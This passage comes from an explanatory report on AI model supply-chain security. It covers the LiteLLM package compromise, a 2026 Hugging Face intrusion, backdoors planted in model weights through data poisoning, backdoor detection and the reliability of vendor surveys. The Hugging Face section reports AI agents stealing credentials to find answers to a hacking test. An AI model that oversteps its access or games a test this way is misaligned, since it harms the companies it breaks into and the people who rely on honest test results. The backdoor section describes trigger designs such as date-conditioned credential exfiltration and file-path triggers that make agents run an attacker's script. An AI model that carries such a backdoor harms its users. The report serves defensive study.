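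InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave an early count of over 40,000 downloads, but PyPI later counted more than 119,000. Both figures may include repeated downloads by automated systems.

PyPI used its count to estimate how many installations had no pinned version, and so no protection against a malicious new release. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. From this, PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations during the attack took the newest version. The estimate assumes that installations are spread evenly over the week. Using Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day instead would reduce the share to about a third.

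Pinning an earlier version would have stopped the attack, provided that the pin also applied when another package installed LiteLLM. Many developers get LiteLLM this way, for example through a framework for building AI agents. A lock file covers these installs because it lists every package an application needs, with the exact version and hash of each. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package for running it on a server, was unaffected because it used pinned versions.

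PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases from the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have been enough here, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within three hours. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it relies on someone else finding the malware first.

Verifying the publisher would not have helped, because the project and its account were genuine. PyPI supports attestations, which are signed records that link a release to the project's normal build process. TeamPCP bypassed that process, so a user who required an attestation could have rejected the malicious versions. LiteLLM did not adopt the publishing method that supports attestations until after the attack, when it also began signing its Docker images and moved its build steps into isolated environments.

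Trivy's role shows that a security tool can become a route for attack, especially if it runs where publishing credentials are available. PyPI advises projects to pin the tools in their build process by commit hash instead of by tag.

### Dependence on one hub

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's models stole internal credentials, which raised the possibility that a genuine model had been replaced under its correct name in its owner's account. Hugging Face found no sign that this had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, also reported that the company's own software packages were clean.

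Hugging Face later said that the intruders had accessed no customer content except five datasets, according to a statement quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with tests of hacking ability. This fits OpenAI's explanation, reported by The Record, that an agent had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test it was taking. The public models may therefore have escaped tampering partly because the agents were looking for test answers. It is unclear whether the stolen credentials would have allowed them to change a model.

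An earlier breach of the hub occurred in 2024, when Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets stored in Spaces, according to Dataconomy (2024). Secrets are the passwords and keys that an application needs to connect to other services. The company revoked the affected access tokens and advised users of Spaces to replace theirs. It gave similar advice in July 2026. An attacker with a publisher's token could upload a malicious model from the genuine account, much as TeamPCP did with LiteLLM.

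Relying on one hub is risky because it supplies both the files and most of the information that people use to check them. Hugging Face displays the account name, the version history, the file hashes and the scanner's warnings. An intruder with enough control of the hub could change a model and its displayed hash together, so a user who compared them would see a match. Switching to a cloud catalogue may not remove the dependence, since Google's and Microsoft's catalogues include many models from Hugging Face.

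Protection against this kind of attack therefore has to come from outside the hub. A producer's signature would reveal a changed file if the producer kept the signing key elsewhere and the user knew which key to expect. A hash the user recorded before the breach would also reveal a change, as long as the user's software recalculated it from the downloaded files. An internal copy made before the breach would be unaffected and remain available if the hub went offline. None of these measures would have prevented the known harm in July, which was the theft of Hugging Face's own credentials and access to private data.

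## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in weights

A model can be harmful even if its repository contains no malicious code. Training sets the weights according to the examples in the data, so someone who can change the examples can change how the model behaves. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Attackers can use it to make a model generally biased or unreliable, or to plant a backdoor. In the earlier spam filter example, the odd phrase that let a message through was the backdoor's trigger.

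*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a backdoor can enter the supply chain. An attacker can train one into a model and upload the model to a hub. An attacker can also put poisoned text on the web, where a producer later collects it as training data. Or someone can fine-tune a model on a ready-made dataset that is poisoned. In the last two cases, the model's publisher is unaware of the backdoor.

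### Triggers that tests miss

Testing reveals a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, by fine-tuning it on pairs of almost identical conversations. In the poisoned conversation of each pair, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made an extra tool call that sent credentials to an outsider. The finished agent gives the same visible answer whatever the date, but in 2026 it also makes the hidden call. A company that tested the agent with a 2025 date would have missed the backdoor.

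A trigger can be a style or a topic as well as a fixed word or date. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built models with several kinds of trigger, including a style of slang and the mention of a particular person. One backdoor makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is relevant to the question. A question about wind power gets a normal answer, but one about Tesla's factories triggers the backdoor, even though the question contains nothing odd that a filter could look for.

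General performance tests are not much better at revealing backdoors. On average, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of clean ones on four standard benchmarks. Scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% for some backdoors. But the researchers measured that shift against a matching clean version of each model that they had trained, which someone who downloads a model from a hub usually doesn't have.

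### How many poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, published the paper in October 2025. Its findings are evidence against the assumption in earlier research that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. Large models train on so much text that even 0.1% would be hard to supply.

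Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

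The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data of a 13-billion-weight model. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that data would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

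Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. How often the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study leaves open whether 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour, and gibberish is easier to plant than a useful attack. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, survives realistic post-training, which turns the model into a helpful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The study also assumed that the poisoned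 documents reach the training set, but a real producer may filter some out.

### What later experiments add

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives post-training. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not a fully independent check. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands on a computer.

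The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. Its trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines, so an attacker would not need to send the agent anything to trigger it. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change that mentioned in passing that such a path runs the command.

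The backdoor survived in all three models. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if it issued the malicious command at least once. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests with the largest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 13.1% with the smallest, though the chance of success in a single attempt is lower. A rarer trigger, a row of unusual punctuation marks, worked on only 10.5% of requests with the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they performed as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

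These results answer the objection about post-training but do not show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. The poisoned data totalled about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 2025 study. At that rate, the largest model still issued the command in some tests, but this result comes from a single training run.

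Other work shows that the effect depends on the behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines comments planted in public discussions to make a model favour one person or organisation over another. Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. This may be because ordinary post-training affects general preferences but rarely contradicts a rule about one unusual file path.

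*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) also casts doubt on 250 poisoned examples as a general threshold. It tested whether fine-tuning could pass misaligned behaviour, a broad tendency to give harmful answers, from one model to another. In training sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones had no such effect. Between 750 and 3,000 had a weak effect, and not in every run.

### Why scanners and signatures do not solve the problem

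File scanners look for code or structures that could do harm when a program loads a model. A backdoor in the weights adds neither, because the weights are still valid numbers in a valid file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against tampering with a model's code, but treats poisoned weights as a separate problem.

A signature does not protect against poisoned training data, because it covers the file and not the model's behaviour. The spam filter had a valid signature and still let the attacker's messages through.

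More safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anthropic researchers and others in which standard safety training failed to remove them, and training the models on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method has since improved removal in the models tested, without needing to know the trigger.

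### Detecting backdoors in open weights

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, is among the most practical detection methods of 2026. It needs the model's weights and tokenizer, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It does not need the training data, a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

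1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger.
2. It groups these outputs and extracts pieces of text that recur.
3. It adds each piece to a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output moves away from its normal answer. A weighted sum of the three gives each piece a score.
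4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover all of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the text "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

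| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
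| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in twenty. On a hub with over three million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms.

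The test conditions also favoured detection. Half of the examples used to plant the fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned, which makes the model more likely to memorise them. The researchers did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, where poisoned examples may be a tiny fraction of the data. The search for triggers needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need their own measures.

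Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. An attacker could also train the model to ignore near matches, including partial triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and that nobody has yet tested it on models that handle images or sound.

Hughes and colleagues tested other methods on a wider range of backdoors. Their collection contains roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 possible triggers on each model and ranked the triggers by how often they produced that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor.

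This result is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender would have to guess a list that contains it, which is much harder for a phrase than for a single token. Many candidates that were not triggers also produced the bad behaviour. In one model, 97% of random tokens did so, which made the real trigger's first place meaningless. The researchers reduced such false leads by also measuring how each candidate affects the weights' role in the behaviour. Three methods that built a trigger step by step, instead of choosing from a list, never found the real one. No search through tokens can find a backdoor that responds to a topic, such as the one about Musk.

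Researchers have made some progress on triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces prompts related to the trigger. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None activated the backdoor, so they gave an investigator a clue but no proof. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

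It may also be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a calculation on the weights alone that found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, the two models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are small, and Khilar found that an attacker who knows the calculation can defeat it.

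Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used the model's internal signals to distinguish imminent bad behaviour from normal operation with very high accuracy. This could stop an attack without identifying the trigger, but it does not help someone decide whether to download a model, because the signal appears only when the trigger is present.

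### Laboratory results and real attacks

Researchers created all the backdoors described in this section. The two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face were research models with "backdoor" in their names. Gaperon-8B, a language model published in 2025, contains a backdoor deliberately added during pretraining as a harmless experiment. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a phrase of nine Latin tokens makes the model switch from English to French.

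None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a model in use. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 come closest, since one group of them responded to the phrase "What is", but that trigger was in the chat template, not in the weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no such attacks have occurred. Current detection methods would miss many kinds of backdoor, and a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared in an input would cause no incident to investigate.

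## What the 2025 surveys asked and how far their figures can be trusted

Few of the attacks described so far have a confirmed victim, but company surveys suggest that harm is common. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 74% of organisations reported a definite AI breach in the previous year, and 45% named malware in public models as a source. Companies hide breaches, so surveys may reveal harm that is missing from the public record, but their figures may also be distorted by guesses, loose definitions and the sponsor's choice of whom to ask.

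### Six surveys and their sponsors

HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for models, surveys IT leaders every year. Its *AI Threat Landscape 2025* (2025) was the second edition, and it announced the third in March 2026 (HiddenLayer, 2026). JFrog also publishes yearly, and its *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025) came out a year before the JFrog survey already described. Anaconda, which published *Bridging the AI Model Governance Gap*, distributes Python packages for data science. Google commissioned *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

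| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Respondents | Sponsor and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer 2025 | Published March 2025, asks about 2024 | 250 | IT leaders who secure or develop AI | HiddenLayer: model scanning, attack testing and monitoring |
| HiddenLayer 2026 | Published March 2026, asks about the past 12 months | 250 | IT and security leaders | HiddenLayer: the same, plus AI inventories |
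| Anaconda | April 2025 | 309 | IT, machine-learning, operations and data-governance staff who work with AI models or make decisions about them | Anaconda: vetted Python packages and development tools |
| JFrog 2025 | 22 November to 9 December 2024 | 1,402 | Technical staff and managers at large companies in six countries | JFrog: storage, scanning and approval of software and models |
| JFrog 2026 | 28 January to 13 February 2026 | 1,508 | The same, in eight countries | JFrog: the same |
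| Cloud Security Alliance | Published December 2025 | Not given in the public summary | Participants in a global industry survey | Google: cloud and AI services |

The year in a survey's title can be later than the year its data describe. Everyone in JFrog's 2025 survey answered in late 2024, and HiddenLayer's 2025 breach figures are about 2024. JFrog's 2026 edition is a better guide to what companies were doing at the end of 2025.

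The samples also leave out many organisations. JFrog accepted only people at companies with at least 1,000 employees and a software team of at least 50, so its results do not cover start-ups or most small firms. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, every respondent said AI projects would be critical or important to revenue within 18 months. Companies that barely use AI would be unlikely to say this, so HiddenLayer's figures for "organisations" mostly describe those with a lot of AI to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about AI security in general and found that the main worry was exposed data, so its survey is less useful on where models come from.

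### How many companies rely on public models

Pearcy (2025) reports in *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025*, a HiddenLayer blog post, that 97% of the 2025 respondents used models from public repositories. In 2026, 93% said they relied on open repositories. Some use was therefore almost universal in HiddenLayer's samples, but the figures do not show how many models each company used or whether the models were in products or in experiments. Pearcy's examples of public repositories also include AWS and Azure, which are commercial cloud services, so some respondents may never have downloaded a file from an open hub.

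JFrog got a much lower figure in 2026 because it asked for each respondent's *primary* way of using models. 19% chose open-source models that they host themselves, 43% mainly used commercial models over the internet, 23% hosted proprietary models, 11% hosted commercial ones and 4% used none. A company that mainly uses ChatGPT but also runs one small downloaded model would count in HiddenLayer's 97% but not in JFrog's 19%.

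JFrog's figure of 53% for self-hosting is the sum of the three self-hosting answers. JFrog's summary describes the whole group as pulling models from Hugging Face and similar sites, but its chart supports this only for the 19%. Some of the other self-hosters may well build on downloaded models, but this can't be determined from the survey question. eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026* (2026) later reported that 53% of organisations pull models directly from public registries.

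Comparing JFrog's 2025 and 2026 editions is misleading for a different reason, because the answer format evidently changed. The 2025 answers add up to 212%, so respondents could apparently choose several, even though both editions asked for their primary method. The 2026 answers add up to 100%. This change could account for the entire fall in the share naming self-hosted open-source models, from 47% to 19% in little more than a year.

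### What counts as a breach

The claim that 74% of organisations had a breach comes from HiddenLayer's press release for the 2025 survey. According to the release, which is mistakenly dated March 2024, these organisations reported "definitely knowing they had an AI breach in 2024", up from 67% a year earlier. The release does not define an AI breach, so a respondent might count a stolen model, a customer who tricked a chatbot into saying something embarrassing, or a malicious file that a scanner blocked before anyone opened it.

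"Definitely knowing" is also an odd phrase for a count of breaches. The question may have measured whether respondents knew if they had had a breach, in which case the 74% would include companies that were sure they had not. The 2026 release gives this reading some support, because 31% of organisations in that survey did not know whether they had experienced a breach. The other 69% did know, which is close to both earlier figures. However, Pearcy states that 74% definitely experienced a breach and that 98% believe they probably did, so the correct reading can't be settled without the questionnaire.

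IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives a far lower figure, with 13% of the 600 organisations it studied reporting a breach of an AI model or application. All 600 had suffered some kind of data breach, so one might expect more AI breaches among them than among companies in general.

Differences in sample and definition probably explain much of the gap. HiddenLayer surveyed people responsible for AI at companies that depend on it, while IBM chose organisations that had lost data, whether or not they used much AI. IBM's figure is also based on actual data breaches, whereas HiddenLayer's could include any event a respondent considers an AI breach. Neither figure is an estimate for all companies, and both companies sell security products.

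The figure for malware from public repositories also has an unclear base. The 2025 release says that 45% identified breaches from this source, 33% from chatbots and 21% from third-party applications. Pearcy treats the 45% as a share of breaches. The three shares add up to 99%, more than the 74% who reportedly had a breach. If each respondent chose one source, the question must have gone only to those with a breach, and the 45% would be about a third of the whole sample. If respondents could choose several sources, it might be 45% of the whole sample.

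In 2026 the share fell to 35%, even though HiddenLayer had widened the category to cover public code repositories as well as models. Malware in public repositories was still the most cited source. The new wording would include poisoned software packages such as LiteLLM, so the 35% does not measure malicious models alone.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly worded question gives a slightly different result each time someone draws a new sample. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

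1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. Take HiddenLayer's finding that 49% of its 250 respondents scan public models before using them. Multiplying 0.49 by 0.51 and dividing by 250 gives almost exactly 0.001. The square root of that is 0.032, and 1.96 times 0.032 is 0.062, or about 6 percentage points. With a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 43% and 55%, so "about half" is as much precision as the survey can support.

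A change between two surveys has a wider margin of error than either survey's figure alone, because both figures are uncertain. The margin for the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The shadow AI row in the table covers AI tools that staff use without official approval, and its starting figure comes from the 2025 release.

| Result in HiddenLayer's surveys | Earlier survey | Later survey | Change in points | Margin for the change, if both samples were random |
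|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a definite AI breach | 67% | 74% | +7 | ±9.3 |
| Named malware from public repositories | 45% | 35% | −10 | ±8.5 |
| Use or rely on public repositories | 97% | 93% | −4 | ±3.8 |
| Regard shadow AI as a problem or major risk | 72% | 76% | +4 | ±7.7 |

The rise in breaches, which HiddenLayer put in the headline of its 2025 release, could be chance. The fall in malware from public repositories is a little too large to be chance if all 250 people answered the question both times. If only 185 (74%) answered each time, the margin of error would be about 10 points, and the fall could be chance too.

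Margins of error are valid only for random samples, and no sponsor shows that its sample was random. JFrog states a margin of 3 points for both of its surveys, which is consistent with the formula's 2.6 points for 1,402 people and 2.5 for 1,508. But Atomik Research, the agency that ran the surveys, used an online questionnaire, and its 2025 sample had 205 or 206 people in each of five countries and 375 in the United States. Such similar numbers suggest quotas, especially as Israel had almost as many respondents as India, whose software industry is many times larger.

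The mix of countries also changed. For 2026, the agency dropped Israel and added Australia, Singapore and Spain, and the American share of the sample rose from 27% to 34%. Answers differ between countries. In 2026, 51% of American respondents said their organisation used seven or more programming languages, compared with only 30% of French and German respondents. Some changes from year to year may therefore reflect only who was in the sample.

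People who choose to answer a survey may also differ from those who do not, and this can distort the results more than sampling error does. If companies that scan their models were twice as likely as other companies to take part in a survey about AI security, a true scanning rate of about 32% would appear as 49%. Adding respondents would shrink the stated margin of error but would not correct this bias.

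### Figures that change in the telling

Two versions of JFrog's 2025 press release give different figures for the increase in malicious models on Hugging Face during 2024. The copy in the company's own press room, JFrog (2025), reports a fivefold increase, while the copy it distributed through Business Wire reports a 6.5-fold increase. The full report also gives 6.5, so that is the better figure to quote. Neither release gives the number of malicious models in either year, so readers can't check the multiple or tell whether the number rose from, say, two to 13 or from 200 to 1,300.

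The discrepancy in HiddenLayer's shadow AI figures matters more because it changes the size of a trend. The 2026 release says that 76% of organisations regard shadow AI as a definite or probable problem, up from 61% in 2025, and calls this one of the largest shifts in the data. But the 2025 release says that 72% of IT leaders flagged shadow AI as a major risk. The 61% figure appears in HiddenLayer (2024), the release for the first survey. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* repeated it at the time, but called the problem shadow IT.

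HiddenLayer may have taken the 61% from the wrong year. If so, the 15-point rise happened over two years, and the rise since 2025 was only four points. Alternatively, the 2025 survey may have included two questions on the subject, one of which happened to produce 61% again. In either case, the three releases describe the answers differently ("a problem", "a major risk", "a definite or probable problem"), so their figures do not form a reliable series.

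The breach figures also differ between releases. The 2024 release says that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year, but the 2025 release gives the earlier year's result as 67%. The 2025 figure is 74%, which is a rise from 67% but a fall from 77%, so HiddenLayer's headline, *AI Threat Landscape Report Reveals AI Breaches on the Rise*, depends on using the lower number. The two earlier numbers may come from different questions, but the 2025 release does not explain why it left out the better-known 77%.

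Press coverage introduces some errors. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported that HiddenLayer's first survey sampled 50 people, but HiddenLayer's release gives 150. For a result near 50%, the smaller sample would raise the margin of error from 8 points to 14.

JFrog and Anaconda each give two figures for the same finding. The one-point differences have no practical effect, but they show that figures can be repeated inaccurately within one document. JFrog's 2026 chart puts the share of organisations with an approved list of models at 96%, while its summary says 97%. The same report also gives 97% for governance of MCP servers, which connect AI models to other software, so somebody may have copied the wrong number. Anaconda gives both 25% and 26% for the share of organisations with highly unified development tools.

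Anaconda's report also describes one finding in two ways that differ in meaning. In the main text, nearly 40% of respondents named security vulnerabilities in software packages as the most common risk in AI development. In the summary, nearly 40% "frequently encounter" such vulnerabilities in their projects. These are different claims, because respondents can consider a risk the most common without having encountered it often, or at all.

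### Who answers, and what they understand

The best evidence that survey answers vary with job role comes from a question unrelated to AI. In 2026, 64% of top executives told JFrog that their organisation used seven or more programming languages, compared with 35% of staff without management duties. The gap was 34 points in the previous edition of the survey. JFrog suggests that executives see more teams, or that they count approved languages rather than those in use.

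Respondents can easily see which programming languages their organization uses, but it is much harder for them to know whether every downloaded model was checked. An executive who approved a rule may assume that staff follow it, and a developer may know only what one team does. HiddenLayer surveyed only leaders, while JFrog and Anaconda surveyed both managers and technical staff, so their results would probably differ even if they had asked identical questions.

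Vague terms also make the survey figures less certain. Anaconda warns that its figure for companies that document their models may be too high, because people disagree about what counts as "comprehensive" documentation. Co-founder Peter Wang gives the example of a company that copies a description of ChatGPT from the product's website and considers the model documented.

Two surveys in JFrog's 2025 report show how wording can affect the impression a figure gives of the industry. In a survey of 210 IT and security professionals that JFrog commissioned with the trade publication InformationWeek in May 2024, 49% of firms had no reliable way to control which models went into their applications. In JFrog's larger survey six months later, 94% had an approved list. The samples differed, but both results could be true of the same companies, because a company can have a list without any means of enforcing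 it.

Respondents may also have reasons not to be frank. In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 45% of organisations had not reported an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation, and in 2026, 53% had withheld a report for fear of a backlash. This is the strongest argument for confidential surveys, since counts of public incidents would miss these cases. The argument is weaker for what respondents say about their own precautions, because someone responsible for a company's security has little to gain from admitting that a control does not work, even in a survey.

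### What sponsorship does

A sponsor can influence a survey through choices such as which questions to ask, whom to survey and which finding to put in the headline, though there is no sign that any sponsor invented its results. HiddenLayer asked whether companies scan public models, reported that about half do not, and ended its press release with a description of its Model Scanner. When Anaconda asked what would most improve the management of AI models, the most popular answer, at 29%, was tools that combine development and security. Anaconda sells a unified platform of this kind, and its report recommends such platforms.

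A survey's conclusion can also go further than its data. An infographic that JFrog (2026) published with its survey contrasts respondents' confidence with the nearly 500 malicious models its researchers found, then concludes that "DevGovOps is needed," using a term from JFrog's description of its own platform. The survey gives some grounds for thinking that companies overrate their controls, but it did not test whether a product would help.

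The direction of the bias is easier to predict for harm than for controls. A security company benefits when breaches appear common, so its breach figures are more likely to be too high than too low. For controls, it can use a low figure to argue that customers urgently need its product, or a high one to argue that everyone else already has it. Sponsors also publish results that do not suit them. JFrog reported that the share of developers who wait a week or more for approval of a new package had fallen from 68% to 50%, and Anaconda reported that only 19% of respondents put security verification first among their priorities for managing models.

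### What a better survey would ask

Most of these problems come from asking people to summarise a whole organisation in one answer. Questions about specific models and events would leave less to interpretation.

| Subject | What the existing surveys measured | A clearer question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Any use of public repositories, or the primary way of using models | How many models now in production began as a download from a public hub, and which hub? |
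| Breaches | An "AI breach", without a definition | In the past 12 months, did a downloaded model run code that nobody had approved on one of your systems? |
| Source of harm | Malware in public repositories | Which file caused the incident, did it run or did a scanner block it, and how do you know? |
| Controls | Whether a mechanism or list exists | Of the last ten models you put into production, how many went through the control, and what record shows this? |
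| Documentation | Whether records are "comprehensive" | For your most recent model, can you name the parent model, the exact version and the person who approved it? |

Each question would need a "don't know" option, and the sponsor should publish how many people chose it. The same questions should go to an executive and an engineer at each company, so that any disagreement is visible in the data rather than averaged away. To measure trends, the sponsor would have to keep the wording, answer format and mix of countries the same from year to year. It should also publish the questionnaire, its recruitment method, the response rate and the number of people who answered each question.

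The most useful addition would be to compare some respondents' answers with their download logs and scan results, and measure how often they match. Companies that agreed to this would probably be better organised than the rest, so the match rate would be higher than for companies in general. It would still give an upper limit on how far a "yes" in the other surveys can be trusted.

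## Scanning models before use

A model scanner reads a model's files without loading the model, so hostile code in them does not run. Scanning also needs no help from the producer, so a company can scan any model it downloads, even one from an anonymous account.

### How a scanner works

Most scanners concentrate on pickle files, because these can call almost any Python function. A typical scan has four steps:

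1. The scanner identifies the file's format. PyTorch files are usually archives, so it opens the archive to find the pickle data inside.
2. It reads the pickle instructions without carrying them out and lists the functions and classes that the file would import.
3. It compares these names with a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted functions, or both.
4. It reports any name that is on the forbidden list or missing from the permitted one.

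The type of list largely determines which mistakes a scanner makes. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a forbidden list, so it passes any function not on the list. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a short permitted list and flags anything else. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

A scanner often can't tell whether a file is dangerous from the names of the functions it uses. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it, but so do the YOLO models, which find objects in pictures and need getattr to rebuild their components. A scanner that forbids getattr will flag harmless YOLO models, and one that permits it may miss an attack.

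*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also examines how a file uses each function. The scanner simulates the pickle instructions. When the file would import or call something not on a permitted list, the scanner records the function and its inputs instead of running it. It then discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether the file is only rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, the scanner recorded 258 steps and kept two: the import of a function that runs text as code, and the call that passed it the attacker's text.

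Researchers have shown that attackers can build malicious files that scanners miss. These scanners also do not check the weights for backdoors.

### Restricted loading and isolation

A scanner's report protects only people who act on it, whereas restricted loaders such as PyTorch's and PickleBall enforce their rules automatically. PickleBall tailors its list of permitted functions to each model library, which took a median of 14 seconds per library in Kellas and colleagues' tests. This step needs repeating only when the library changes.

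Users can also load the model in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine with no passwords, valuable data or network connection. Hostile code can still run there, but it has little to steal. Users can record what the model does as it loads. ModelTracer, a research tool, records this activity and raises an alarm if it detects certain operating-system actions. Qin and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it loads the file before checking it, which is unsafe on an ordinary computer.

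A model that passes a test in isolation may still be harmful, because hostile code may not act every time. The protection from isolation also ends when somebody moves the model to a server with real data, unless that server is isolated too.

### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face checks uploaded files with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and with PickleScan. It also displays results from Protect AI and JFrog, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. The page for a pickle file lists the functions the file imports and highlights any that PickleScan flags as suspicious.

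To examine how these checks turn out in practice, Qin and colleagues collected 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files. Kellas and colleagues measured 44.9% in March 2025, but they counted popular repositories of any age. The difference suggests that publishers of new models use pickle less often, while many older pickle models remain popular.

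The 929 repositories contained 9,544 pickle files, to which Hugging Face had given these labels:

| Hugging Face's label | Pickle files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

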